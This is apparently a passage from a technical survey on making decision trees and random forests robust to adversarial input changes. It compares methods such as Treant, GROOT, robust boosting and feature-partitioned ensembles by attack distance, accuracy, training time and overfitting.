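There are fewer results for forests, but they show the same pattern. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* measured the average L-infinity change that an exact attack needed on 100 test inputs per dataset. In forests of 60 trees, robust splits raised this average from 0.244 to 0.396 on breast cancer data and from 0.072 to 0.154 on diabetes data. In forests of 1,000 trees for the digits 2 and 6, it rose from 0.121 to 0.341. Accuracy on unaltered inputs hardly changed, falling from 76.0% to 75.3% on the diabetes data.

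Robust splits multiplied the distance by 1.62 on breast cancer and 2.14 on diabetes. Yang and colleagues' retraining changed the distance little on datasets with the same names, but they used different attacks and forest settings, so the comparison is rough. The fairest comparison would be with a random forest retrained on adversarial examples, but none of the studies of robust splits includes one.

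Robust splits also helped under L1 and L2, where adversarial boosting had done harm. On boosted trees for the digits 2 and 6, the average change needed rose from 0.721 to 1.843 under L1 and from 0.182 to 0.781 under L2.

Calzavara and colleagues built random forests from Treant trees and ran the same exhaustive attacks on them as on adversarial boosting. On census records, with the attacker's largest budget, the Treant forest had a ROC AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for adversarial boosting. Trees grown with the four-arrangement shortcut scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. On malware data, where the attacker could only switch three yes-or-no features on, the shortcut and Treant both scored 0.97.

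Part of Treant's lead over adversarial boosting may come from its use of a forest, since ordinary forests usually lost less performance under attack than ordinary boosted trees in the same experiments. Another part comes from which features the models use. When predicting wine quality, the Treant forest almost ignored residual sugar and volatile acidity, two features the attacker could change, while the other two hardened models relied on them.

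A forest of Treant trees is also more conservative than necessary. Treant trains each tree against an attacker who spends the whole budget on that tree, but a real attacker has one budget for the whole forest.

### Changing the features each tree sees

Some defences don't change the split score but make the trees depend on different features. Suppose seven trees use non-overlapping sets of features. An attacker who can change two features can affect at most two votes. If six of the seven trees classify an input correctly, at least four still do after the attack, so the majority vote is still correct. This protection applies only to L0 attacks, and each tree has less information to work with.

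*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser form that works with any type of classifier. It scores each feature by adding its share of total importance to one minus its share of total sensitivity. Importance is how much accuracy drops when the feature's values are shuffled, and sensitivity is how much accuracy changes when small noise is added to them. A feature with 30% of the importance and 10% of the sensitivity scores 1.2, while one that the model doesn't use scores 1.

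The method uses these scores to form subsets of features and trains a separate classifier on each subset, using noisy copies of the data. A random selection of the classifiers then classifies each new input. As a result, an attacker who can see only the predictions needs more attempts to find the decision boundary.

Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues report better resistance to attack and good ordinary accuracy on synthetic data. But they measure success by the number of queries an attack needs, and a high number doesn't mean adversarial examples are rare or far from the original inputs. The noisy copies are also random, so unlike a robust split, they don't account for the worst case.

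### The price in accuracy and time

Robust trees usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. At depth 4, robust boosting raised ordinary test error from 22.7% to 27.3% on diabetes, from 3.4% to 6.9% on the RNA data and from 1.7% to 3.6% on the shoes. The increase was at most 0.3 points on the digits, and the error fell slightly on one pair of road signs. Adversarial training raised the error more on most of these datasets, reaching 10.9% on the RNA data.

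The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the budget. With a training budget of 0.2, the 2019 method's accuracy on the RNA data fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. Andriushchenko and Hein chose a budget of 0.025 for the same data so that a robust model could stay reasonably accurate. On ten-class handwritten digits, by contrast, the 2019 method with a training budget of 0.3 matched the ordinary model's accuracy of 98.0%, while the average change an attack needed rose from 0.072 to 0.373.

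Training time varies just as much. Doubling the number of training points roughly doubles GROOT's training time, as it does for ordinary trees, but can quadruple it for robust boosting and Treant. In Vos and Verwer's tests, which used Treant's existing software, GROOT was on average about a hundred times faster than Treant. In their later work on optimal trees, they still treated GROOT and Treant as the best of the methods that choose one split at a time.

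Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, gave each method 48 hours per dataset to train, tune its settings and verify the result. Treant mostly ran out of time on the three largest datasets, even though none had more than 10,000 rows. Forests grown with GROOT or the four-arrangement shortcut clearly gave the best accuracy under attack for their training time.

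However, those forests typically took a long time to verify. Tuning makes this worse because every candidate model needs a robustness check. Robust boosting has an advantage here because its bound can replace the exact solver. For its ten-class digits model, the bound gave an upper limit of 15.8% in 4.6 seconds, while the solver took five and a half days to establish the exact figure of 12.5%.

Choosing the budget also takes time. Gerlach and colleagues proposed setting it at the level where attacks on an ordinary forest succeed against about 10% of the inputs it classifies correctly. Using a tenth of the trees made finding that level between ten and more than a thousand times faster, and the number of trees had little effect on the level found once there were enough of them.

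### Whether robust trees overfit

Robust tree training adds no adversarial examples that the tree could memorise. In robust boosting, the training loss also covers every change within the budget, which leaves little room for overfitting to the attack. The model can still overfit to the training inputs (the gap $E-D$).

Robust boosting also shows signs of overfitting when the trees are deep. At depth 8, it kept only 1 round on the breast cancer data, 2 on diabetes and 5 on RNA, about as few as adversarial training did. Because both methods stopped early, early stopping is weaker evidence that adversarial examples cause the overfitting.

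Deeper trees also did worse on the first pair of road signs. As depth increased from 4 to 8, the robust error of the robust trees rose from 4.7% to 10.6%, and their error on unaltered signs rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. Ordinary boosting got worse on both measures too, so the cause is probably ordinary overfitting rather than anything to do with the attacker. Andriushchenko and Hein also found that capping the leaf values had a noticeable regularising effect, so training for the worst case still seems to benefit from the usual precautions against overfitting.

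Robust splits may reduce overfitting in other cases. On radar data from the ionosphere, a single robust tree in the 2019 study was 98.6% accurate on unaltered inputs, and an ordinary tree was 92.9% accurate. The study suggests that thresholds with few points nearby are also less affected by random noise in the training data. But the test set had only 70 inputs, so the difference is four errors. On the diabetes dataset, the robust tree was six percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one.

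Adding robustly trained trees to an ensemble can make it less robust. On forest cover types, going from 20 to 200 boosted trees raised the 2019 method's accuracy from 77.5% to 89.4%, but the average input change an attack needed fell from 0.125 to 0.073. Overfitting could explain this, as could an ordinary tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. Robust error on the training data would distinguish the two, but the study measured robustness only on test inputs.
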